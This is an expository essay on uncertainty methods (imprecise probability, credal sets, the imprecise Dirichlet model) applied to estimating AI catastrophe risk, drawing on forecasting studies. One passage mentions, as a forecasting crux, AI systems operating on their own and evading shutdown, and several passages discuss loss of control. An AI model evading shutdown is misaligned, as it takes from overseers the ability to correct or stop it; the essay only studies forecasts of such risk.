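# Possibility theory, belief functions and imprecise probabilities for assessing unprecedented AI catastrophes

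## The problem of estimating an event that has never happened

Risk assessment normally produces a probability. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting past fires, and an engineer can estimate the chance that a valve sticks by testing a thousand valves. Neither method works for a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence (AI), because none has happened. Researchers, company heads and forecasters still often give its risk as a single number.

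Since the 1960s, statisticians, engineers and computer scientists have developed other ways to represent uncertainty when the evidence is too thin to single out one number. A credal set, the central tool of imprecise probability, contains every probability distribution that the evidence allows. Belief functions, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer introduced, let evidence support a group of outcomes without dividing that support among them. Possibility theory, as Didier Dubois and Henri Prade developed it, grades each outcome by how little evidence there is against it. Engineers and climate scientists have used these tools for decades on problems such as soil contamination and sea-level rise. Whether they suit AI risk is a newer question, which arises because single-number estimates of that risk vary so widely.

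### 20% and 0.12%

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2024, describes an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Of the 22 participants, eleven were worried about AI, all of them experts in a relevant field. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters, who have proven records at predicting events, and two domain experts. Everyone estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined this as either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years in which the population stayed below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year.

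The median concerned participant started at 25% and finished at 20% after eight weeks. The median sceptic went from 0.10% to 0.12%. The final figures differ by a factor of more than 160.

The gap remained even though the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well. It is also unlikely to narrow much in the next few years. The participants searched for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would most change the two sides' views. One of the best was whether the evaluator METR, then called ARC Evals, would find AI systems able to operate on their own and evade shutdown. On average across the possible answers, learning the result would narrow the gap between a median pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

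The groups differed in their starting points. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often meant extinction for less intelligent ones, as it did for large mammals on most continents. Their estimates were much closer over a thousand years and for a wider set of bad outcomes, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group.

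Twenty-two people, picked because they disagreed, cannot show how opinion is distributed among experts at large. A newer and broader source is the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, which answered questions on catastrophe in May and June 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. "Catastrophe" here means that more than a tenth of the people alive die within five years. Humanity might survive and recover from that, so these figures are not directly comparable with the 20% and the 0.12%. Even so, changing the assumption about the next four years changes the median expert estimate fivefold.

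### Where a probability comes from

The most familiar source of probabilities is frequency. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) explain in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* that, on this reading, a probability reflects how often something has happened in past observations. To estimate one, the analyst needs a reference class, the set of past cases similar enough to the event to supply a frequency. For a driver's risk of an accident, the class might be other drivers in the same city, or drivers of the same age in the same city with the same kind of car.

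There is never one correct reference class, but for common events this does little harm. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, suggest that the choice of data might shift estimates for car accidents by about 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. For AI catastrophe, the candidate classes include animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reject them all, arguing that none bears on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

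That judgment may be too harsh, because the extinction of large mammals is some evidence about what happens to less capable species. But the slow pace of historical change is some evidence too, and each camp in the adversarial collaboration had in effect chosen one of these reference classes and extrapolated from it. The record contains no further cases that would show which class is the better guide.

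We can sometimes use a tested theory to estimate the probability of an event that has never been observed. Astronomers can estimate the chance that an asteroid will end a civilisation because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size rises, so they can extrapolate to larger impacts than any observed. Data from nuclear weapons tests, with some physics, give a rough threshold for the impact energy that would darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this estimate because asteroids are a purely physical system. AI risk depends on technical progress and on how governments and companies behave, and no theory of these has passed comparable tests.

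Breaking the event into steps helps less than one might hope. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the risk that influenza research would start a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, multiplying the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that containment then fails, but their results differed by more than seven orders of magnitude.

The remaining basis for an estimate is judgment. Beard and colleagues reviewed 66 sources that put numbers on existential hazards and found that 45% relied at least partly on opinion without direct reference to a model, data or analytical argument. These included every source on AI. Later panels and surveys are larger and better organised, but they still collect judgments.

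Expert opinion is a legitimate source of probabilities. Many sciences use it, and on the Bayesian account a probability is a degree of belief. A person starts with a prior, the probability held before looking at the evidence, and revises it by a fixed rule as evidence comes in. In most scientific work the prior hardly matters, because people who start with different priors reach similar estimates once they have enough data. Beard and colleagues point out that the prior has a disproportionate effect where evidence is sparse. The adversarial collaboration seems to be an example, since eight weeks of argument barely changed the two priors.

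### The argument that the numbers should stay out of policy

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments' use of these forecasts, not to forecasting itself. A state that restricts people, for instance by limiting the open release of AI models, owes them reasons they can examine. A probability can be such a reason if it rests on a suitable reference class or on a theory that others can check. Without either, a forecaster might still appeal to the accuracy of their past forecasts.

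Their most original argument is that even this fails for rare events. Suppose forecaster F always reports the true probability, while forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1%. On a one-in-a-million event, G is wrong by a factor of ten thousand. If G's floor is ε (here 0.01) and the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, F and G give different forecasts for only a fraction ε of events, and their scores on those events differ little. F's average lead is on the order of ε² under the logarithmic score and ε³ under the Brier score, two standard rules for scoring forecasts against outcomes. The random noise in an average over N events shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N, so detecting F's lead takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ forecasts (a hundred million) with the logarithmic score, or 1/ε⁶ (a trillion) with the Brier score.

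Those totals assume that F and G forecast different events. If they forecast the same events, much of the noise cancels and roughly a hundred thousand questions would be enough, which is still far more than any tournament includes.

Existing track records do not show whose estimates of AI extinction risk are more reliable. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants, in which the median AI expert put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's near-term questions had answers, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups had done about equally well on them.

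Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They mention reasons for bias in the other direction but set these aside because they think the burden of proof lies on whoever wants to restrict others. They conclude that governments should reject limits on AI development and prefer policies that make sense across "a range of possible estimates of AI risk" and still help if the risk is negligible.

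The obvious reply is that somebody has to decide anyway. The philosopher Huw Price made this reply to the general objection a year earlier, in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). He argues that risk managers normally use rough and contested probabilities drawn from experts' qualitative views, and that there is no alternative when doing nothing is itself one of the options. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers were aiming for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman later surveyed estimated it at nearer 1 in 100. There was no large trial to settle the matter, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch. Price also places the burden of proof on the opposite side from Narayanan and Kapoor. He would require very strong grounds for dismissing a danger to everyone, because wrongly dismissing it would be far worse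 than wrongly taking it seriously.

In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Molly Hickman (2024) of the forecasting platform Metaculus argues that people who refuse to give a probability still use one, in vaguer words such as "negligible". Narayanan and Kapoor hold that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, and they want policies that suit a range of estimates. Hickman asks how large the increase would be and which range they mean. A reader commenting on the original essay similarly pointed out that if the estimates are that unreliable, policies should work when the risk is high as well as when it is negligible.

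These replies seem right as far as they go, but they do not justify any particular number. A government that declines to estimate the risk still faces it, but 3% and 20% remain as poorly supported as before. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has acted despite this uncertainty. In October 2026 he explained that he had joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute partly because he did not know how worried he ought to be. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) adds that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would exceed eight million. The multiplication is correct, but the 0.1% is an assumption that nobody can derive from past cases or a theory.

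Narayanan and Kapoor's advice already involves reasoning with a range, but they give no method for setting its upper and lower bounds.

### Chance, ignorance and the list of outcomes

Part of the difficulty is that a single number has to represent two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance variation. Someone about to roll an ordinary die knows everything relevant about it and still cannot say which face will land upwards. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, as when the die's faces are covered and might all be sixes or include none. The same person might put the probability of a six at one in six for both dice, but uncovering the faces of the second die could change that estimate to 0 or 1, whereas inspecting the ordinary die further would not change it.

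Most of the uncertainty about AI catastrophe is like the uncertainty about the covered die. The participants in the adversarial collaboration disagreed about how long AI will take to far surpass human abilities, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well societies will respond. Chance plays some part in all of these, but mostly people do not yet know how such systems and societies behave.

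A bare percentage does not convey this distinction. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he put the probability of human extinction from AI within a decade at over 10%, and the figure spread far beyond the field. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) notes that inside a laboratory 10% can be "shorthand for enormous uncertainty", whereas the public hears it as it would a failure rate for aircraft. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, has called 10% "not unreasonable". *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes him as adding that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

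One old way to handle ignorance is to spread probability evenly over the possible outcomes. To do this, the assessor needs a frame, which is a list of mutually exclusive outcomes that they take to be complete. If the frame contains only catastrophe (C) and no catastrophe (S), and the assessor has no reason to favour either, each gets a probability of 1/2.

A second assessor with the same knowledge of AI divides S into futures where humans keep control of AI throughout and futures where they lose it for a time and recover without catastrophe. Her frame has three outcomes with a probability of 1/3 each, so the probability of C is 1/3. A third assessor, who also knows no more and no less, leaves S whole and divides C by cause, into misuse by people and loss of control. He also gives each of his three outcomes 1/3, but two of them are catastrophes, so the probability of C is 2/3.

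The physical symmetry of an ordinary die justifies spreading probability evenly over its faces, but AI forecasters have no such symmetry to rely on. Few would simply spread their probability evenly, but their answers can depend just as heavily on how the question is presented. A 2025 forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, describes an earlier survey by the institute on human extinction by 2100. People who answered in percentages gave a median of 5%. When the survey asked for odds of "1 in X" and gave some example probabilities for comparison, the median fell by a factor of 750,000, to about 1 in 15 million.

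An assessor could avoid these difficulties by saying that the probability is between 0 and 1, which is true but gives a minister nothing to act on. To be more useful, the assessor has to choose a narrower range and show which evidence justifies it. What should a statement of risk contain when most of the uncertainty behind it is ignorance?

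## Single-number probability and the case for it

Many statisticians would say that the risk of an unprecedented AI catastrophe should be stated as a probability, just like the risk of a house fire. They accept that ignorance makes the number harder to find and less stable, but they see no need for a different kind of mathematics. They argue that anyone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability is making a mistake.

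Probability has three basic rules. No event has a probability below 0. An event that is certain to happen has a probability of 1. If two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other does is the sum of their probabilities. If the frame contains only two outcomes, catastrophe (C) and no catastrophe (S), then P(C) + P(S) = 1. Anyone who gives C a probability of 0.25 must also give S a probability of 0.75, even if they have little evidence of safety.

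The rules do not define what such a number means for an event that can happen only once. *Concerns, challenges and directions of development for the issue of representing uncertainty* (Flage, Aven and colleagues, 2014) describes two readings. On the betting reading, P(C) is the price at which the assessor would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if C happens and nothing otherwise. No one would be left to collect the payment after human extinction, so the other reading may suit the worst outcomes better. On that reading, giving C a probability of 0.25 means being as uncertain about C as about drawing a red ball from an urn in which a quarter of the balls are red.

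### The Dutch book argument

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used the betting reading to defend the rules. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees that one side loses. Suppose an assessor values the ticket on C at 0.3 and the ticket on S at 0.8. A bookmaker sells her both for 1.1. Exactly one ticket will pay 1, so she loses 0.1 whatever happens. If she had valued them at 0.1 and 0.8, the bookmaker would have bought both from her for 0.9 and collected 1, so she would again have lost 0.1. She avoids a guaranteed loss only if her two prices add up to 1.

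The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives similar sets of bets that guarantee a loss for someone who breaks either of the other rules. It also covers the converse, that if a person's prices obey the rules, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. John Kemeny and Sherman Lehman proved this independently in 1955.

Ramsey and de Finetti were concerned with a more basic fault, a kind of inconsistency that remains even if the assessor refuses to bet or never meets such a bookmaker. The two tickets together guarantee a payment of 1, and she has valued that payment at 1.1.

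Even so, the argument does not determine which number to choose. A sceptic who assigns catastrophe a probability of 0.12% and its absence 99.88% is as safe from a guaranteed loss to the bookmaker as someone who assigns them 20% and 80%.

The Dutch book argument also assumes that the assessor will buy and sell at the same price. Suppose she would pay up to 0.1 for the ticket on C but would not sell it for less than 0.3, and would pay up to 0.7 for the ticket on S but would not sell it for less than 0.9. The bookmaker can then sell her both tickets for at most 0.8 or buy both from her for at least 1.2, and neither trade guarantees her a loss. She avoids the Dutch book by refusing to trade at prices in between, although the philosopher Adam Elga has devised a pair of bets meant to show that this is irrational for another reason.

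Leonard Savage's defence of probability relies on choices instead of prices. *The anatomy of the squizzel* (Cooke, 2004) illustrates it with two lottery tickets. One pays $10,000 if France wins the next football World Cup and $100 if not, and the other pays the same amounts depending on whether the United States wins. Someone who picks the French ticket believes in a French win at least as strongly as in an American one. Savage proved that if a person's choices satisfy certain axioms, exactly one probability distribution represents their beliefs. One axiom is that preferences are transitive. Another implies that the choice between the tickets should not reverse if both also pay $10,000 when Belgium wins.

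Cooke thinks the great merit of this approach is that it ties the number to something observable. He asks what it would mean to give a "degree of possibility" that the Loch Ness monster exists. He complains that advocates of alternatives to probability seldom answer such questions, though he credits Didier Dubois with a serious attempt. The challenge is fair, and any alternative meant to inform a government has to meet it.

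But Savage's method requires a definite preference between any two tickets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) distinguishes having no preference from being indifferent. If a person is indifferent between two tickets, adding a dollar to one makes them prefer it. If they have no idea how the two compare, they may still have no preference after the dollar is added, and it is not obvious that rationality requires them to be able to compare the tickets.

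### Cox's theorem

In 1946, the physicist Richard Cox gave an argument that involves neither bets nor choices. He asked what rules a system for reasoning about plausibility must follow to extend ordinary logic to propositions that nobody can prove or disprove. *Constructing a logic of plausible inference* (Van Horn, 2003) sets out the requirements in a modern form.

Cox's theorem assumes that the plausibility of a proposition, given some information, is a single real number, and that logically equivalent propositions have the same plausibility. The plausibility of "not A" must depend only on that of A, and must not rise when A becomes more plausible. The plausibility of "A and B" must depend on how plausible B is and how plausible A would be if B were true. With some more technical conditions, the theorem shows that any such system is probability theory, perhaps on a different scale, such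 as odds instead of percentages.

Most of these requirements are hard to reject once the first is in place. Van Horn calls the first requirement arguably the most fundamental difference between the Bayesian approach and its rivals, because belief functions and possibility theory describe the uncertainty about an event with a pair of numbers. Two numbers let an assessor report weak evidence both for and against catastrophe. A single number can't do this, because weak support for C then means strong support for S.

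A single number also makes any two propositions comparable, so an assessor must be able to say whether an AI catastrophe by 2100 is more likely than three heads in a row, less likely, or exactly as likely. Van Horn defends this requirement mainly on practical grounds. We measure time, distance and temperature with single numbers, and a single probability gives a simple decision rule, which is to choose the action with the highest expected value. These are good reasons to prefer probability where it works, but they do not show that every state of evidence determines a single number. Colyvan (2004), in *The philosophical significance of Cox's theorem*, likewise concludes that the theorem does not show that probability is the only coherent way to represent uncertainty.

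In a comment on Bayesium's *probability theory does not extend logic*, Van Horn points to a newer theorem that does not need the first requirement. It derives the single number by requiring the extended logic to keep various properties of ordinary logic. Critics of probability would then have to say which of those properties they are willing to give up.

Van Horn also gives a Bayesian reply to the problem that an even spread of probability depends on the frame, the list of possible outcomes. In Glenn Shafer's example, life around the star Sirius gets a probability of 1/2 if the outcomes are "life" and "no life", but 1/3 if they are "life", "planets but no life" and "no planets". Van Horn replies that the second list assumes life needs planets, since it leaves out life without them, and that this extra information may properly lead to a different probability.

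That works for Sirius but less well for AI, because an assessor can split the safe futures in two without having learned anything about AI. A Bayesian could answer that nobody has to spread probability evenly, but then the number needs another basis.

### How Bayesians express ignorance

Bayesians often represent ignorance with a second-order probability, a probability distribution over the unknown chance of an event. Pearl (2013), in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, compares an ordinary coin with one that a crooked gambler has made in his basement. An observer might think it 80% likely that the gambler's coin is fair, 10% likely that it lands heads 60% of the time and 10% likely that it lands heads 40% of the time. The average chance of heads is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.5, the same as for the ordinary coin, and the spread around that average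 represents the observer's doubt.

For a single bet the spread makes no difference. Kyburg (2013), in *Higher Order Probabilities*, shows why. If the possible chances are p₁, p₂ and so on, and the observer gives them weights w₁, w₂ and so on, the probability of the event has to be the weighted average:

P(C) = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

An observer who bet at any other price would be open to a Dutch book. She could find the expected value of an action by working it out for each possible chance and averaging the results, or by averaging the chances first. Both methods give the same answer because they differ only in the order of the additions.

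Suppose engineers have operated one valve a thousand times and it stuck 250 times. A second valve is a new design, and they think it is equally likely to stick 1% of the time or 49% of the time. Each valve has a probability of 0.25 of sticking on its next operation. If sticking would cause a loss of 100 and a backup that prevents the loss costs 20, the engineers should buy the backup for either valve, because the expected loss without it is 25. Many people would feel less comfortable about the new valve, but the calculation doesn't reflect that.

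The two valves' probabilities change differently with new evidence. If the old valve sticks once more, its probability of sticking stays at about 0.25. If the new one sticks on its first operation, the weight on the 49% hypothesis rises from 0.5 to 0.98, and the probability of sticking again rises to 0.48. If it works the first time, the probability that it sticks next time falls to 0.17.

This affects whether it is worth gathering information before deciding. Suppose a test could show which kind of valve the new one is. If the valve sticks 1% of the time, the engineers can skip the backup and accept an expected loss of 1. If it sticks 49% of the time, they pay 20 for the backup. The average cost falls from 20 to 10.5, so the test is worth up to 9.5. The same test would be worth nothing for the old valve. A Bayesian can therefore justify more research into a poorly understood risk than into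 a familiar one with the same probability.

Pearl accordingly treats confidence in a probability as depending on how little it would change if we learned more about the causes at work, whether or not we actually will. A doctor may give a patient a 10% chance of stomach cancer from the clinic's general rate, and asking about symptoms may change that figure a great deal. If the patient refuses to answer any questions, the figure will stay at 10%, but the doctor has no more reason to trust it. Similarly, the stability of the sceptics' estimates in the adversarial collaboration does not by itself show that those estimates were based on much evidence.

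The weights also need a justification. *Interval-Based Decisions for Reasoning Systems* (2013) raises the question of why someone who is unsure of a probability should be sure of the probabilities of its possible values. A small error in the weights can change a decision, just as a small error in the original probability can.

Sensitivity analysis avoids some of this difficulty by varying the probability to see when the recommended action changes. The backup is worth buying whenever the probability of sticking is above 0.2. For AI, the median sceptic and the median concerned participant would both support a measure worth taking at any risk above 0.01%, but they would disagree about one worth taking only above 5%. Someone still has to decide how far to vary the probability, and an analyst who reports the whole range is in practice no longer giving a single number.

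O'Hagan and Oakley (2004) argue that probability is the only logical way to represent uncertainty, and that imprecision arises when we ask experts to state their probabilities. An expert who gives a median and a few other points has not specified a whole distribution. Analysts usually fit a convenient curve to these points, but Oakley and O'Hagan (2007) point out that this ignores the many other distributions that would also match them. They propose using probability to represent the uncertainty about which distribution is the expert's.

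Their view fits cases where an expert has a definite opinion and reports it badly. It is harder to apply to the survey on human extinction whose median answer fell sharply when the format of the question changed. A better question might have revealed what the respondents believed, but it seems at least as likely that many had no settled number to report.

Flage and colleagues object for a different reason. A person who both assesses a risk and makes the decision knows how good her evidence is, but a minister who receives a probability of 0.25 from a panel cannot tell whether it rests on abundant data or on a string of strong assumptions. Flage and colleagues want assessors to report the background knowledge along with the number. They also concede that experts may find it no easier to agree on the two ends of a range than on a single value.

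### The chance that the argument is wrong

Probability theory can also represent doubt about the reasoning behind an estimate. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a safety study that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the study's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the soundness of the argument, then

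P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The second half of the formula, the risk from a flawed argument, is then one in a million. That is nearly all of the total risk, which is about a thousand times the study's own figure.

One in a thousand is at the low end for serious flaws. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of papers in a large biomedical database would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also describe a flawed safety analysis, done before physicists began colliding heavy ions at Brookhaven in New York. It put the chance of producing a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion per year, partly because natural collisions in space had not destroyed the Earth or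 the visible stars. Five years after the collider started, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weak evidence, because nobody would be around to observe a planet that had not survived. Their corrected analysis gave an even lower risk, but until then the case for the collider's safety had relied on a flawed argument.

Ord and colleagues then consider the Large Hadron Collider, which critics feared might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. That would have killed at least the 6.5 billion people then alive. If society would accept no more than 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, P(X given not A) × P(not A) must be below about 1.5 in ten million. If only one in 10,000 safety arguments of this quality contains a serious error, the probability of disaster given such an error must be below 0.15%.

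Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what value to give this last probability, since it concerns what happens when our understanding of the physics fails. They conclude only that the safety report had not settled whether the collider was safe. Adding independent arguments can help, because it makes it less likely that every argument fails. The collider's defenders argued that black holes would evaporate, that any that did not would keep their electric charge, and that even if both claims were wrong, the long lives of certain dense stars ruled out rapid destruction.

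Doubt about the argument behind a moderate risk estimate could just as well lower the estimate as raise it. But an estimate of one in a billion can barely fall, while it can rise a great deal.

The same asymmetry affects low estimates of AI risk. Suppose the median sceptic, at 0.12%, allows a 10% chance that her reasoning is unsound. If she would then adopt the concerned group's 20%, her overall probability becomes 2.1%. If she would still say 0.12%, it does not change. If she would then have no estimate, and the risk could be anything from 0 to 100%, the formula gives an overall probability between 0.11% and 10.1%.

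## Credal sets: keeping every probability the evidence allows

If the median sceptic has no estimate to fall back on when her reasoning proves unsound, she ends up with a range of probabilities, from 0.11% to 10.1%. Imprecise probability lets her keep the whole range instead of picking one number, since nothing she knows favours one over another.

### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn that holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The probability of drawing a red ball is 1/3, but the probability of drawing a black ball could range from 0, if all 60 are yellow, to 2/3, if all 60 are black.

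There are 61 possible mixtures, each with a different probability distribution over the three colours. Someone who knows only this much can keep all of these distributions, a collection the philosopher Isaac Levi called a credal set. The lower probability of an event is its smallest probability across the set, and the upper probability is its largest. For red, both are 1/3. For black and for yellow, they are 0 and 2/3. "Black or yellow" has a probability of exactly 2/3, because the probabilities of black and yellow add up to 2/3 in every distribution in the set.

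Ellsberg considered two choices, the first between betting on red and betting on black, and the second between betting on "red or yellow" and betting on "black or yellow". Many people choose red and then "black or yellow", which avoids both bets with unknown chances. No single probability distribution fits these preferences. Preferring red to black implies that red is more likely, but preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" implies that black is more likely, because yellow wins under either bet.

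The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on imprecise probabilities notes that many experiments have found this pattern, though some found it less often than expected. It also gives a rival explanation from Al-Najjar and Weinstein, who think people are applying a habit from ordinary life, where someone who offers a bet usually has an advantage.

If the choices are reasonable, they count against O'Hagan and Oakley's view that imprecision arises only when people report their probabilities. Someone who had a definite probability but reported it badly would still choose as that probability requires, and no probability requires these choices. Levi went further, arguing in a passage that Elga quotes in *Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that the evidence can make a definite number "unwarranted and arbitrary".

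### Buying prices, selling prices and p-boxes

The statistician Peter Walley, whose 1991 book is the classic work on imprecise probability, interpreted the bounds as prices. For the ticket on catastrophe (C), the lower probability is the highest price at which the assessor would buy, and the upper probability is the lowest price at which she would sell. Between those prices she does neither. If the two prices are equal, she has an ordinary single probability. If she would pay nothing for the ticket and would not sell it for less than 1, her bounds are vacuous, meaning they commit her to nothing.

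Walley required such prices to meet two conditions, which Cuzzolin (2021) sets out in *Uncertainty measures*. One is that they avoid sure loss, so nobody can use them to make a Dutch book. This holds exactly when at least one probability distribution satisfies all the bounds, meaning the credal set is not empty.

The other condition, coherence, requires each of the assessor's prices to reflect what her other prices commit her to. Suppose she would sell the ticket on C for 0.3 but pay at most 0.6 for the ticket on no catastrophe (S). Selling the ticket on C gains her 0.3 if there is no catastrophe and loses her 0.7 if there is one. Buying the ticket on S for 0.7 would have the same results, so she is already willing to pay 0.7 for it. Nobody can exploit her figure of 0.6, but it understates what she is willing to pay, so coherence requires her to raise it to 0.7.

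Many estimates concern a quantity, such as the year of the first catastrophe. A cumulative distribution curve shows the probability that the quantity is at or below each value. A probability box, or p-box, consists of a lower and an upper cumulative curve and represents the credal set of all distributions whose curves lie between them.

A panel's upper curve might reach 10% in 2050 and 30% in 2100, while its lower curve reaches 1% and 2% in the same years. The probability of a catastrophe by 2100 is then between 2% and 30%. The cumulative probability reaches 10% in 2050 at the earliest, and may still be below 10% in 2100. Engineers use p-boxes when they have too little data to settle on one distribution, and climate scientists have used them for sea-level rise.

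### Learning from evidence

When new evidence arrives, the assessor updates every probability distribution in the set by Bayes' rule and finds the new lowest and highest probabilities.

The newly designed valve, which sticks either 1% or 49% of the time, illustrates this. If the engineers cannot justify giving the two possibilities equal weight, they might allow any weight from 0.1 to 0.9 on the 49% hypothesis, which puts the probability of sticking between 0.06 and 0.44. If the valve then sticks on its first operation, the range becomes much narrower, from 0.42 to 0.49. If it works, the range is 0.04 to 0.40, which is barely narrower than before, because even a valve that sticks 49% of the time works about half the time.

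### A catastrophe that has never happened

In *Inferences from Multinomial Data* (1996), Walley asked what someone can conclude about a bag of coloured marbles without knowing which colours it might contain. He wanted an answer that would not depend on how the observer lists the possible colours. Spreading probability evenly over the colours gives answers that change with the list, as it did for the three assessors with different frames.

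Walley's solution, the imprecise Dirichlet model, starts from a standard type of Bayesian prior called a Dirichlet distribution. Such a prior works as though the observer had already drawn s marbles, of which a share t were red. After n real draws, of which a were red, the probability that the next marble is red is (a + st)/(n + s). Walley fixes s but lets t take every value between 0 and 1, so the lower and upper probabilities are

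a/(n + s) and (a + s)/(n + s).

Before any draws, the bounds on the probability of red are 0 and 1. If one of the first six marbles drawn is red and s is 2, the bounds are 1/8 and 3/8. They are the same whether the observer lists the colours as "red, blue, green" or just "red, other". For the old valve, which stuck 250 times in 1,000 operations, the range is only 0.2495 to 0.2515.

For an event that has never happened, a is 0, so the bounds are 0 and s/(n + s). AI has been a field of research for about 70 years. If each year counts as a trial without a catastrophe and s is 2, the probability of a catastrophe in the next year is between 0 and 2/72, or about 2.8%. The lower bound stays at 0 however many years pass without a catastrophe, because those years can never show that one is possible.

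The upper bound is much higher over a longer period, because a yearly chance of 2% or 3% adds up. For the 74 years from 2027 to 2100, the same model gives a range of 0 to 76%. The adversarial collaboration's estimates of 0.12% and 20% both fall inside that range, so on this model the absence of past catastrophes does little to settle the disagreement.

The upper bound also depends heavily on s. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, describes s as the number of observations needed to halve the distance between the bounds. If an assessor sets s at 2, two quiet years are therefore enough to lower her upper probability from 100% to 50%. If s is close to 0, she treats an event that has not yet happened as practically impossible, and if s is unlimited, no amount of evidence changes her bounds.

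Walley suggested a value between 1 and 2, according to *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2009). Bernard recommends 1 or 2, partly because the bounds then include the answers from common frequentist methods and some standard Bayesian priors.

These values may be too low for rare disasters. In *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models*, Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013) studied a system with four redundant components. Of 36 recorded failures, 35 involved a single component, one involved two, and none involved more. Their initial upper probability that a failure would disable all four was 0.5%. With s = 2, the 36 observations reduced it to less than 0.03%, and they considered this drop far too steep.

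Troffaes and colleagues suggest asking an expert how many single-component failures it would take to halve the upper probability of a larger failure. Their answer for this system was 10, which leaves the upper probability at about 0.11%. Using s = 10 raises the upper bound for an AI catastrophe next year from 2.8% to 12.5%.

The figure of 70 trials is just as open to dispute. The model assumes that the order of the observations doesn't matter, so it gives 1960 and 2026 equal weight. But no computer program of 1960 could have caused a catastrophe, so that year's safety is little evidence about today's systems. An assessor who counts only the past five years gets an upper bound of 2/7, or 29%. Even those years differ, because AI became much more capable during them. Another assessor might count a thousand releases of AI models as the trials and get an upper bound of 0.2% per release. The two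 assessors have chosen different reference classes, and the formula gives no basis for choosing between them.

### When evidence does not narrow the range

The imprecise Dirichlet model starts with vacuous bounds for the next trial, but data can still narrow them. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2009) explains that this is possible because the model is not vacuous about the underlying chance. The model includes only Dirichlet distributions with a fixed s, which limits how strongly any of them can resist new data. Without a limit like this, a credal set may never narrow, a problem philosophers call belief inertia.

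In the simplest case, there are two hypotheses, H₁ and H₂, and an assessor allows H₁ any probability from 0 to 1. She then receives evidence that is ten times as likely if H₁ is true as if H₂ is true. This updates each probability p in her set to 10p/(1 + 9p), so 50% rises to 91%, 1.1% to 10%, and 0.1% to only 1%. The evidence raises every probability between the two extremes, but the range is still 0 to 1, because any final value can be reached from a low enough starting value. Stronger evidence would also leave the range unchanged.

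With only two hypotheses, the assessor can solve the problem by excluding extreme starting values, as the engineers did when they kept the weights for their valve between 0.1 and 0.9. This doesn't work when the unknown is a chance that could take any value. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, imagines a coin of unknown bias that lands heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses. Suppose every member of the set starts with a probability of heads between 0.1 and 0.9, and one starts at 0.85, held as firmly as if it rested on 6,000 earlier tosses. After the 1,000 real tosses, that member's probability of heads is (5,100 + 500)/7,000, or 0.8.

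Vallinder proves that, for every value in the starting interval and every sequence of tosses, the set contains a member that ends at that value. Any one member would approach the coin's true chance of heads with enough tosses, but the range never becomes narrower than it was at the start, because the set always contains another member that responds more slowly to the tosses.

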